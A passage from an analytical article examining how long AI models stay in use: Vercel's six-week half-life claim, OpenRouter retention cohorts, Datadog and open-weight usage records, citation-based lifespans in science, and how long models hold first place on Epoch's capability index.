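It is unclear whether these launches drew enough requests. In its first 12 days, Astra accounted for 7.7% of all spending on the gateway, and Fable 5.1 accounted for 3.7%, according to TechCentral.ie. Both are expensive, so their shares of requests were probably smaller. Between 4 and 16 September, Astra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 71% of spending on OpenAI's models but only 27% of the tokens. Much of the increase would have had to come from cheaper new models. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are likely candidates if they also came out after August, since more teams used each of them than used Opus 5.5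 in October.

The monthly age bands would help distinguish a cluster of launches from a lasting change. TechRadar describes a trend towards early adoption that began in June. Launches in September can't explain an increase in June, July or August, but the gateway's rapid growth could. TechRadar's September figure of almost 17% for models under two weeks old is harder to use, because a month with several major launches would probably have a high figure anyway.

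A fall in the share on young models in November would support the view that the autumn cluster caused the increase, but a steady share would not rule it out. Fable 5.1 and Astra became two months old in the first days of that month, and Opus 5.5 did on the 22nd. If the cluster caused the increase, the share should fall as these models leave the group. But Clubic reported that Google had unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon and that Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so new models were joining the group as the older ones left, which could keep the share steady.

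### Anthropic's share of spending

Another figure in the November edition changed so much and so suddenly that Vercel may have changed its method. TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic took 64% of the gateway's spending in August, and at least 61% in every month since December. According to Clubic, the November edition puts Anthropic's share at about 32%, half its December level.

If 32% is half, the December figure was about 64%, which agrees with the earlier editions. Vercel therefore doesn't seem to have revised its older figures. It may still have changed the total for recent months, or widened it to include products that customers hardly used in December.

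One possible explanation for the fall in Anthropic's share is that Vercel's total now includes spending on images and video. Vercel's August edition described the largest labs' shares as shares of token spend, and customers don't pay for images and video by the token. Clubic's translation of the November edition refers to every dollar spent on the platform, and image and video had their best month in October. This is a guess from the wording, and Anthropic may really have lost share.

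A real fall is more plausible than it first seems once growth is taken into account. If the gateway's total spending kept growing at July's rate of 37% a month, Anthropic's absolute spend was only 6% lower in October than in August. Data from outside the gateway are consistent with a small change. In Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which tracks what American businesses pay for AI, token spend rose by 0.5% on Anthropic and 2.1% on OpenAI in October.

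It is less clear who gained the share that Anthropic lost. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that OpenAI is gaining ground and that businesses are turning to cheap open-weight models for some tasks. On the gateway, open-weight models rose from 14% of spending in August to about 23% in September, which accounts for about nine of the 32 points Anthropic lost. OpenAI had about 15% in October, slightly less than its 16.1% in June. If open-weight models kept their September share, about 30% of October's spending went to Google, xAI and everyone else. Gemini 4 Argon may account for some of that, and a wider total may account for some of the rest.

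A new total for spending wouldn't directly affect the share of requests on young models. But rapid growth brings in new customers, who would distort even a comparison within one edition. A team that joined in October and chose Opus 5.5 raised the share on young models without shortening the life of any other model, because it had no older model to leave. Vercel could avoid this by repeating the comparison with only the teams that were active at both dates, as it did in August when it measured how much large teams had changed their mix of models.

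### Half-lives by launch month

A direct test would group models by release month and calculate a half-life for each group using the same definition. The best measure for the headline claim is the number of teams that use a model as their main one. The half-life would be the time it takes for the seven-day average of that number to fall from its peak to half the peak. Models that have not yet fallen that far should stay in the calculation as unfinished cases.

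Only Vercel can check whether the half-life has shrunk for teams over the whole period. Outsiders could check this for shares of requests, using Vercel's leaderboard data. The weekly update *July 10, 2026 - July 17, 2026* says Vercel made that data available in July.

The half-life has shrunk if most models in each cohort have a shorter half-life than those in the cohort before. The table below lists cohorts whose launch months are known, with some of the models in each. A full version would cover every month and model and give the median half-life for each cohort. If a model takes four weeks to peak and another six to lose half its use, it must be ten weeks old before its half-life can be measured. The November edition's data ended on 31 October, so July was the last month whose models had all reached that age.

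| Launch month | Models include | All at least ten weeks old by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 May 2026 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 August 2026 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, GLM 5.2 | 8 September 2026 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 9 October 2026 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 | 9 December 2026 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 9 January 2027 |

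## How to check the figure against other records of use

The six-week half-life describes the customers of one service, and people who want to change models have a particular reason to choose it. Other records cover software companies, scientists and people who run models on their own servers. The durations in these records range from 18 days to about six years, in part because the users differ and each record counts something different.

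### Who uses a gateway

Clubic pointed out in its article on the November edition that the gateway's users unsurprisingly switch often, because easy switching is its main appeal. Teams that expect to switch have more reason to sign up than teams that plan to keep one model.

Such selection can change a half-life a great deal. Suppose that a fifth of a model's users are frequent switchers whose use halves every six weeks, and that the rest are settled users whose use halves every year. Their combined use takes about 36 weeks to halve, but a service that attracted only the frequent switchers would record a half-life of six weeks for the same model. This is why a figure from a gateway may not apply elsewhere.

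The gateway's records leave out customers who send their requests straight to a lab, and some of them may have started on the gateway. A company whose product succeeds with one model has a reason to negotiate a discount with the lab that makes the model. If the company then bypasses the gateway, the records show the model losing a customer, even though the company may be using it more. This doesn't happen with every direct contract, because Vercel still counts teams that bring their own keys if their requests pass through the gateway.

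Developers can change models by editing one line of code, but deciding to change takes longer. A Vercel exercise has developers send the same prompt to their current model and two alternatives, then compare the answers and costs before editing the model's name. Vercel's *Best AI models for developers in 2026* (2026) compares the choice of model to a setting that a team will revisit each quarter.

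Quarterly reviews are enough to produce a half-life of about six weeks. If teams review their choice of model every 13 weeks, on dates spread evenly over the quarter, and always switch, half of a model's users at any given time will leave within six and a half weeks. But only a third will leave within a month, which is too few to match the claim that three in four teams move on within a month of a model's peak.

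### OpenRouter's user cohorts

OpenRouter is a service much like Vercel's AI Gateway, so its records can be used to check whether only Vercel's customers use models so briefly. Those records don't cover people who use models without a gateway.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. OpenRouter then offered more than 300 models to millions of developers and end users, and over half of its use came from outside the United States.

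For several leading models, the paper groups users into cohorts by the month they first tried the model, and gives the percentage of each cohort that was active in each later month. A user counts as active in any month they use the model at least once, even after a long gap. This is a much looser test than whether the model is still the user's main one.

Most cohorts shrank quickly. The authors call the exceptions "foundational cohorts".

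| Model | User cohort | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | About 40% still active in month five |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | About 40% still active in month five |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Stayed far above all later cohorts |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | All | Every cohort fell to a low level |
| DeepSeek R1 | April 2025 | Rose again around month three |
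| DeepSeek Chat V3-0324 | July 2025 | Rose again around month two |

*The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, an essay by the lead author about the same curves, gives slightly different numbers: almost 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in month five and roughly 40% for Claude 4 Sonnet in month four (Aubakirova, 2025).

If users leave at a constant rate, a cohort that keeps 40% of them after five months has a half-life of about 16 weeks. The essay's numbers give 14 weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts five-month retention for AI models between high single digits and about 40%, compared with roughly 90% for business software and a few percent for a typical mobile game. A cohort that keeps 8% of its users after five months has a half-life of about six weeks, so Vercel's figure is close to the half-life of OpenRouter's weakest cohorts and much shorter than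 that of its best ones. These half-lives are based on average loss rates over five months. Because the losses come early, a cohort loses its first half sooner than the average suggests.

A model can lose most of its users within a month of its peak and still have a foundational cohort. Suppose 100 teams use a model at its peak, of which 40 adopted it at launch and 60 have just started trying it. If half of the launch adopters and a tenth of the newcomers still use it a month later, 26 teams remain. That is close to the one in four that Vercel's figures imply, but 20 of the 26 are launch adopters who may stay for a long time.

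The DeepSeek curves show that some users left for a month or two and then came back, so users described as having "moved" may not have left for good. The paper's proposed explanation is that they tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work, though a price change or an outage elsewhere could have the same effect. A count that ends one month after the peak would include all of them as lost users.

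### Why some early users stay

Aubakirova and colleagues explain the foundational cohorts by the fit between a model and a task, which they compare to the glass slipper that fits only Cinderella. Developers have valuable tasks that no existing model does well enough or cheaply enough, and they try each new model on them. When one works, they build their software around it, and a later model has to be good enough to justify rebuilding.

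Another explanation is that early users differ from later ones. Aubakirova writes that people who arrive later are often experimenting casually or have already met their needs elsewhere. Such users might leave any model sooner than launch-month users would.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no strong first cohort, so the simplest version of this explanation, that launch-month users are always more loyal, doesn't match the data. But users could still differ between launches, since a launch that attracts a lot of attention may draw more companies with serious projects than a minor one does.

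The authors take the poor retention of these two models as a sign that neither was the first to solve an important problem. This argument is circular because they use retention both to identify a good fit and to show its effects. To avoid this, they would need a separate measure of fit, such as a list of difficult tasks and the first model to pass each one.

Competition from newer models can't be the whole explanation either. In November 2025, people who had started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June had the same alternatives as those who had started in September. More than a third of the June cohort was still active, while Aubakirova reports that the autumn cohorts soon disappeared almost entirely.

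The loose definition of an active user may also inflate retention for early cohorts. Accounts that use dozens of models are the most likely to try a new one in its first month. They are also likely to send it at least one request in a later month, perhaps only to compare it with another model. They would then count as retained even if they never relied on the new model.

OpenRouter could test these explanations by following the same accounts across several models. If the accounts that kept Claude 4 Sonnet also kept most other models they tried, the difference is in the users. If they dropped the others as fast as everyone else, fit is the better explanation. Without this comparison, the study is good evidence that some users stay for months but weak evidence of why they stay.

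### Applications in production

Datadog sells software that companies use to monitor their applications, so its records mostly describe products in daily use. Its report *State of AI Engineering* covers more than a thousand customers. In March 2026, the most common model in their request records was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old and had already been removed from ChatGPT.

These companies adopt new models quickly but are slow to drop old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of organizations in its first month, when 19% were still using its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and 22% were using GPT-4o. On Vercel's gateway, Sonnet 4.6 processed most of the Sonnet family's tokens by its first full month. The two records can both be accurate, because replacement looks much slower when you count organizations than when you count tokens.

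The older models' shares had declined, but the number of organizations using them may have grown. OpenAI's share of organizations fell from 75% to 63% in a year while the number using its models more than doubled, so the total number of organizations must have grown at least 2.4-fold. The number of organizations using GPT-4o therefore rose unless more than 52% of them were using it a year earlier.

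Datadog's records are biased in the opposite direction from the gateway's. A company is more likely to pay for monitoring when it intends to keep an application running, so short experiments are probably underrepresented. Datadog also hand-picked the models it charted and did not calculate a half-life.

### Hosted and self-run open-weight models

AI Ping is a Chinese service that routes requests for open-weight models to the companies that host them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of its requests from October to December 2025. The DeepSeek-V3/R1 group, whose first models were about a year old, still had the largest share, 32% of requests among the 16 model families shown. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 had about 25%. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after later Qwen releases.

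Li and colleagues, several of whom work for AI Ping, suggest that teams tend to keep a version once they have tuned their prompts and tested their application with it. They warn that their data can't establish this, because they didn't follow users from one version to the next. The DeepSeek-V3/R1 group may also include later updates under the same names, so some users could have moved to a newer version without appearing to.

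People who run open-weight models themselves, without an outside provider, often use a program called Ollama. Some leave their servers open to the public internet without a password. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for these servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded which models each one listed.

The median model name appeared on 18 of the 362 days with data. That is less than half of Vercel's six weeks, but the median counts every name equally, however few installations had it. Many of the 26,087 names were rare variants, and the ten most common accounted for about a third of all listings. Some of those ten, such as llama3 and mistral, appeared on 360 days. The scans also don't measure use, because they count a model even if it never receives a request.

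A model name can stay in the data all year even if no single server does, because it counts as present whenever at least one server lists it. The median internet address appeared on only five days. Xu and colleagues found a related effect in versions of the Ollama software. The share of servers running versions with one known security flaw fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Across the five flaws they studied, at most 2.9% of the affected addresses had upgraded by the end. New customers can make the models on a gateway look newer in the same way.

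### Scientific papers

Trišović covers the longest period, 2019 to 2025, and is the only one of these researchers to measure whether models' lifespans have shrunk. She tracked 62 language models through 108,514 scientific papers that cited them.

A paper can cite a model without using it, so she had GPT-4.1 mini classify the sentences containing the citations. She prompted it to pretend to be the paper's author and indicate whether the authors only mentioned the model, used it unchanged, or trained it further. A paper counted as adopting a model if at least one sentence was classified as use or further training. She found 22,504 such papers.

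Trišović checked the classifier against sentences that people had labeled. Its false positive rate was 6%, and it found only 57.6% of the sentences that described real use (its recall). She argues that low recall reduces the counts without changing the shape of the curve. That is right if the classifier misses the same fraction of papers every year, but that fraction may change as a model ages. If its errors are independent, the classifier misses 42% of papers that describe their use of a model in one sentence, but only 8% of those that do so in three. Researchers probably write less about a model once everyone knows it, so the classifier would miss more papers late in a model's life. This would shorten the measured lifespans of long-lived older models most, hiding some of the trend that Trišović found.

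The time from release to peak adoption fell from 48 months for models released in 2019 to 18 months for those released in 2023. In a separate calculation on individual models, time to peak fell by 27% with each later release year, and lifespan, the period in which use stays at or above half its peak, fell by 23%.

| Release year | Peak of the group's curve | Oldest age in the data | Models past their peak | Models still rising |
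|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 48 months | 78 months | 13 | 0 |
| 2020 | 40 months | 66 months | 5 | 1 |
| 2021 | 35 months | 54 months | 7 | 0 |
| 2022 | 24 months | 42 months | 13 | 1 |
| 2023 | 18 months | 30 months | 19 | 1 |

Trišović excluded models that are still rising, which could bias the recent groups downward because only the faster 2023 models had time to peak by 2025. But the table shows just three models excluded for this reason, only one of them from 2023, so the exclusions alone can't explain much of the trend.

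The length of the record is a bigger problem. In every group, the curve peaks at around 60% of the oldest age in the data. A real shortening could produce this pattern, but so could a method that tends to place the peak at a similar fraction of any record's length.

To check for such effects, Trišović repeated the calculation without the newest models. The trend weakened but remained, and she argues that a false trend would have collapsed toward zero. It might not have, because the remaining groups still have records of different lengths. The last column below shows how much the time to peak would shrink each year if the peak always came at the same fraction of the record.

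| Release years included | Models | Yearly fall in time to peak | Fall from record length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 57 | 27.2% | 21% |
| 2019 to 2022 | 38 | 23.5% | 19% |
| 2019 to 2021 | 25 | 17.9% | 17% |

Comparing the groups at the same age avoids this problem and supports Trišović's view that newer models peak sooner. At two and a half years, adoption of the 2019 models was still rising. Adoption of the 2023 models had already dropped by about 0.4, on a scale where each model's best year is 1. The shift towards earlier peaks therefore seems real, but the rate of 27% a year is much less certain.

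Part of that drop could also come from missing papers. The drop happened in 2025, and Trišović used a copy of the Semantic Scholar database from February 2026. If the database hadn't yet added all the papers from late 2025, every model would appear to decline in that year. The effect would be largest for the 2023 models, which have only three yearly data points.

Even if the change is real, it may reflect a single event. Adding the peak ages to the release years puts all five peaks between about the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. Researchers may have replaced most of their older models in one wave after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The 2019 models would then have lasted longer than the 2022 models because they came out longer before the wave, and there would be no steady shortening to continue in later years.

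The lifespans are less reliable than the peaks. The curvature of the fitted parabolas implies a lifespan of almost six years for 2019 models and about two years for 2023 models, but for both, use falls to half its peak around or after the end of the data. Trišović also tried thresholds from 30% to 70% of the peak and got nearly the same yearly decline each time. That result was almost certain, because changing the threshold on a parabola multiplies every model's lifespan by the same number. A more informative check was to treat each family of models, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, as a single model, which gave declines of 27% for time to peak and 21% for lifespan.

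Time to peak in science is still much longer than in Vercel's figures. Even if it keeps falling from 18 months at Trišović's full rate of 27% a year, it will reach four weeks only for models released around 2032. Some old models also remain popular with researchers. In 2025, adoption of RoBERTa Large, a 2019 model, was still 79% of its peak.

### Why the durations differ

| Record and period | What it counts | Duration |
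|---|---|---|
| Vercel, to October 2026, as reported by TechRadar | Use by gateway customers, in an unknown unit | Half-life of about six weeks |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, to November 2025 | OpenRouter users active at least once in a month | Half-life of about 16 weeks for the best cohorts |
| Datadog, March 2026 | Requests from monitored applications | Most common model nearly two years old |
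| Li and colleagues, October to December 2025 | Requests for hosted open-weight models | Leading group about a year old |
| Xu and colleagues, February 2025 to February 2026 | Days on which any exposed server listed a model name | Median of 18 days, and 360 for some common names |
| Trišović, 2019 to 2025 | Scientific papers that used a model | Peak at 18 months and lifespan of about two years for 2023 models |

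Part of the spread arises because some users can switch models more easily than others. Someone writing code with an agent can choose another model from a menu and judge the result the same day. A company with a product in daily use has to check that the new model doesn't break anything. A scientist who changes models halfway through a study may have to repeat earlier experiments. Papers also appear months after the work, so a model could hardly reach its peak in the scientific literature within four weeks.

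Changing the code is probably a small part of the work of switching models. OpenRouter makes switching about as easy as Vercel does, yet some of its users kept the same model for five months. An application needs the same testing and adjustment with or without a gateway.

The records also differ in who still counts as a user. Datadog counts organizations, so a company that has moved 90% of its requests from GPT-4o to a newer model still counts as a user of both.

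The leading models at Datadog and AI Ping are the ones that lasted, not the many that users abandoned, so their ages don't show how long a typical model stays in use. GPT-4o could lead Datadog's records after two years even if most models lost half their use within weeks.

Vercel could use its own data to separate the effect of how hard it is to switch models from the effect of counting methods. It already sorts traffic by type of product, so it could calculate separate half-lives for coding agents and back-office agents, using the same unit and definition for both. If the difficulty of switching matters as much as these records suggest, models should last longer in back-office agents, which companies build into their own procedures, than in coding agents.

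## How to tell a loss of users from a loss of the lead

Teams that leave a model within weeks of its peak may have left because a better one came out, which is an obvious explanation, but usage records alone can't confirm it. An analyst also needs a record of how capable each model was and when.

Most models never rank first, so they have no lead to lose. By July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had scored 168 models released since the start of 2023, and only 18 of them had ranked first since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Vercel's half-life of about six weeks describes the use of a typical model, which never held the lead.

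### How Epoch AI scores capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, combined from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A single benchmark can't cover several years of progress, because it stops distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark:

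expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The estimated values of C, D and k are the ones that together best match all the recorded scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new one only on a hard benchmark, and a third on both, the third model's scores connect the other two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this stitching benchmarks together. The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the scores rise in a roughly straight line over time.

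The fit determines only how far apart models are, so the scale needs two fixed points. These appear to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, set at exactly 130 and 150, because Epoch's September data give no margin of error for either. GPT-5 came out almost 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Seven weeks in first place

In its July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counted the days from each record-setting release to the next. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. The seventeen models that had led since GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

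Seven weeks in first place is close to Vercel's six weeks of use, but a new leader typically scores only slightly higher than the last. In data from 1 September, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the highest score rises by about 1.9 points in seven weeks (14 × 7/52). The median margin between one leader and the next in the same data is 2.0 points. The 90% intervals around the leaders' scores are between 2.8 and 9.3 points wide, so the typical margin is smaller than the uncertainty about either model's score.

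| Model | Took the lead | ECI | 90% interval | Margin | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.5 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 49 |
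| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | 84, to the launch of Fable 5.1 |

Epoch treats any increase in the score as a change of leader. It expects several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. A simple alternative is to require a new leader to beat the old one by at least two points. With the September scores, this rule lengthens the median lead from seven weeks to about 14 weeks, and GPT-4's lead from almost 12 months to 14 months.

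Individual leads are also fragile because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In July, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead by 162.48 to 161.71. If the July order had stood, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for 131 days, longer than any model except GPT-4. Instead, a shift of about one point in the gap between the two models split that period into leads of 47 and 84 days.

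The median lead is steadier, and it hasn't shrunk since early 2024. Of the 16 completed leads after GPT-4's in the September data, the first eight and the last eight both have a median of about 48 days. The average fell from 58 days to 46 because the first eight include three leads of 12 weeks or more. Fable 5's lead has since matched the shortest of those three.

In 8 of the 17 changes of leader in the September data, OpenAI overtook one of its own models. It held first place continuously from December 2025 to June 2026 with four successive models. Counting by lab instead of by model would show much longer leads. This weakens the case for reading the chart as a sign of much fiercer competition, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* partly does.

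### Tunguz's 41 days

Tunguz (2026) wrote in July that the average frontier model stays in first place for 41 days. This is close to Epoch's median and almost exactly six weeks, but the three figures don't confirm each other, because the 41 days is not an average and doesn't measure time in first place.

Tunguz cites his own earlier post for the six-week figure. The post lists how long rivals took to match or surpass four leading models: 366 days for GPT-4, 11 for GPT-4 Turbo, 141 for OpenAI's first reasoning model and 41 for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The average is 140 days and the median is 91. The 41 days is only the most recent gap on the list.

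DeepSeek-R1 also never took the ECI lead. It came out in January 2025 and scored 139.7, while o1, released a month earlier, scored 142.7. Their 90% intervals don't overlap, which is rare among models released so close together. DeepSeek got close to the lead quickly and cheaply, but o1 stayed in first place for another two months.

### The autumn 2026 releases

Epoch's July analysis ends before the busiest launches of the year. The closest thing to an update is Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 launched two days before Astra reached the gateway, so by those dates it led for two days, far too short a time for users to have adopted it and left.

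These scores show no sudden jump in capability. Epoch's trend line, extended to 3 September, gives 165.3, less than a point below Astra's score. So the frontier was moving at about its usual speed just before the months when, according to Vercel, young models' share of requests rose sharply.

Lee also shows that the leader depends on the subject. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Coding agents are one of the gateway's largest uses, so a team could have had good reason not to switch to Astra, the new overall leader.

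The leader also depends on who is measuring. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes its own Intelligence Index, and it revised this index twice within about a week of Astra's release. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by a Turkish broadcaster, gives the scores:

| Version of the index | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
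| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

Neither model had changed, but a five-point lead disappeared because Artificial Analysis had added new tests, removed one that the best models had nearly solved, and raised the weight of secret test questions from 20% to 45%. At the tied score, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. That price difference matters more to many customers than a few points on an index.

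By late November, the leaders had changed, but the rankings still disagreed. Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the leading models all tie at 62. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 professional tasks, though they call it bad at software engineering.

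A model can also rank first without being good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Fable 5 lost users while it led

Fable 5 is the clearest case of users leaving a model that no other model had overtaken. By Epoch's September scores, it held first place throughout August. That month, nine in ten of the teams using it cut back, and its share of the gateway's spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. At that rate, its share had a half-life of about three weeks. Growth of the gateway can't explain the fall, because total spending would have had to rise 2.7-fold in a month to keep spending on Fable 5 level.

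Opus 5, the most common replacement, had come out on 24 July at about half Fable 5's price per token. Its ECI was 161.6, 0.9 points below Fable 5's, while version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index scored it higher, at 51 to 50. Teams that switched to it gave up little or no measured capability. TechCentral.ie doesn't report what share of the teams that switched chose Opus 5, so most may have chosen other models.

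Price was probably the main reason for these moves, but progress made them possible. Six weeks after launching Fable 5, Anthropic could offer nearly the same capability at half the price.

Some of the decline may also have come from teams ending their trials. Most of the July teams were new to Fable 5, and many may have only wanted to see what it could do. The gateway's customers also seem to have tried it more eagerly than other businesses. It took about a fifth of the gateway's spending on Anthropic's models in July, while Tunguz cites Ramp data that put its share at 11% a month after launch.

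Fable 5 had already lost all its gateway users once, in the June suspension, which had nothing to do with rivals or price. Vercel reported that within four days of its release, Fable 5 reached 22% of Opus 4.8's request volume.

Vercel concluded that the work had returned but the customers were different, because nine in ten of the teams in July were new. That figure doesn't show that the June customers stayed away. For example, if 50 teams tried the model during its few days in June and 500 used it in July, 450 of the July teams could be new even if every June team came back. To measure how many customers Fable 5 lost, Vercel would have to report what share of the June teams came back.

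### Models that gained use without leading

Kimi K3 gained heavy use without taking the lead. It came out in July with an ECI of 157.3, about five points below Fable 5 and roughly level with the frontier in late February. Its daily volume tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, and total use of Kimi models more than quadrupled that month.

Vercel called this demand new because the older Kimi models lost little volume, but some of K3's work could have come from other labs. Vercel writes that K3 and GLM 5.2 were the first open-weight models to run a meaningful share of the workloads that closed models used to handle. The four largest closed labs' combined share of token spending fell to 89% in July, after seven months at 93% or higher. But total spending grew by 37%, so these labs still collected at least a fifth more than in June, though K3 may have taken some of their growth.

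Use of Google's models did shrink in July, apparently because of price. Most of the token share that Google lost went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants, where Google's share fell by more than half in a month. DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, cost about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token and processed nearly a fifth of all tokens. DeepSeek had not overtaken Google in capability, since even its more expensive V4 Pro had an ECI of 149, compared with 154 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

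An old model can also gain use. In July, 85% of the token volume that OpenAI added on the gateway went to GPT-5 Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model. GPT-5 Nano was then almost a year old and 21 points below the frontier.

### Fradkin's three launches

An earlier study of OpenRouter found the same mixture of replacement and new demand. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily token counts for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined how use of competing models changed when three new ones arrived.

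- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, replaced its predecessor. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as the new model's rose, but there was no obvious change for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash, fully released on 5 February, quickly passed several cheap or fast competitors. None of them declined at the same time.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived in late March. Its use rose quickly, again with no obvious fall elsewhere.

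Fradkin interprets the two Gemini launches as expansions of the market. He also found that popular applications used several models at once, which he calls multi-homing. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code, for example, both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Such applications can add the new leading model without dropping the one they already use.

OpenRouter's growth weakens the evidence for pure expansion. Daily volume rose from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion in the three months, or about 70% a month. A competitor whose use stayed flat was therefore losing share quickly, and some of the new model's tokens could have come from customers who would otherwise have chosen that competitor. Fradkin acknowledges that his method assumes that no other large event happened at the same time and that the launch itself didn't bring people to OpenRouter.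 The second assumption is doubtful for Gemini 2.5 Pro because OpenRouter first offered it in a free version with limits on use.

The study can't test a six-week half-life because its data end 46 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release and less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's, too early to show a lasting decline. Use of new models jumped and then stabilized within a few weeks, which roughly fits Vercel's time to peak.

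Claude 3.7 Sonnet was popular without being the most capable model. It had the highest average volume of input tokens of any model in the sample, although it never led the ECI. On one coding benchmark, it scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% at less than half the price per input token. Fradkin suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities that benchmarks miss. Claude 4 Sonnet, which later had one of OpenRouter's foundational cohorts, never led the ECI either.

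Fradkin's study also suggests a better use for Fable 5's suspension. Economists use the diversion ratio to measure competition between products. It is the share of one product's lost customers who go to a particular rival. Estimating it usually requires a change in price or availability, and the suspension provided one by removing Fable 5 from the gateway overnight. Vercel could check which models the affected teams used during the following three weeks.

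### Most tokens run on models below the frontier

If most work goes to models that are well behind the best one, a change in first place can directly affect only a small part of total use. Tunguz (2026) estimated in August that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models whose Artificial Analysis score was more than 10% below the best score that week. His data cover 30 weeks, from November 2025 to May 2026, and only the most popular models that OpenRouter names. The share going to models within 10% of the best score was about 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks and 14.6% in the last thirteen.

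The 10% limit affects which models count. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best score was 53, so a model would have needed 47.7 to qualify. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 and would have missed the limit by less than a point, although few customers would consider it a weak model.

The choice to measure tokens matters even more. In the week of 10 August, six models processed about 80% of the named tokens at an average price of $0.50 per million, while Fable 5 cost $20. If models near the frontier cost just ten times as much per token as the rest, their 16% of the tokens would account for about two-thirds of the spending. The estimate also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, a bias Tunguz acknowledges. It is good evidence that most text on OpenRouter comes from cheaper models, but not that most customers or most spending have moved away from frontier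 models.

### Turnover and the pace of AI progress

Even time in first place is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. If the top score rises by P points a year and N models take the lead in that year, the average lead lasts 1/N years and the average margin is P/N points. The average length of a lead therefore depends only on N. If a lab released the same progress in two half-sized steps, each model would spend half as long in first place, but AI would not improve any faster.

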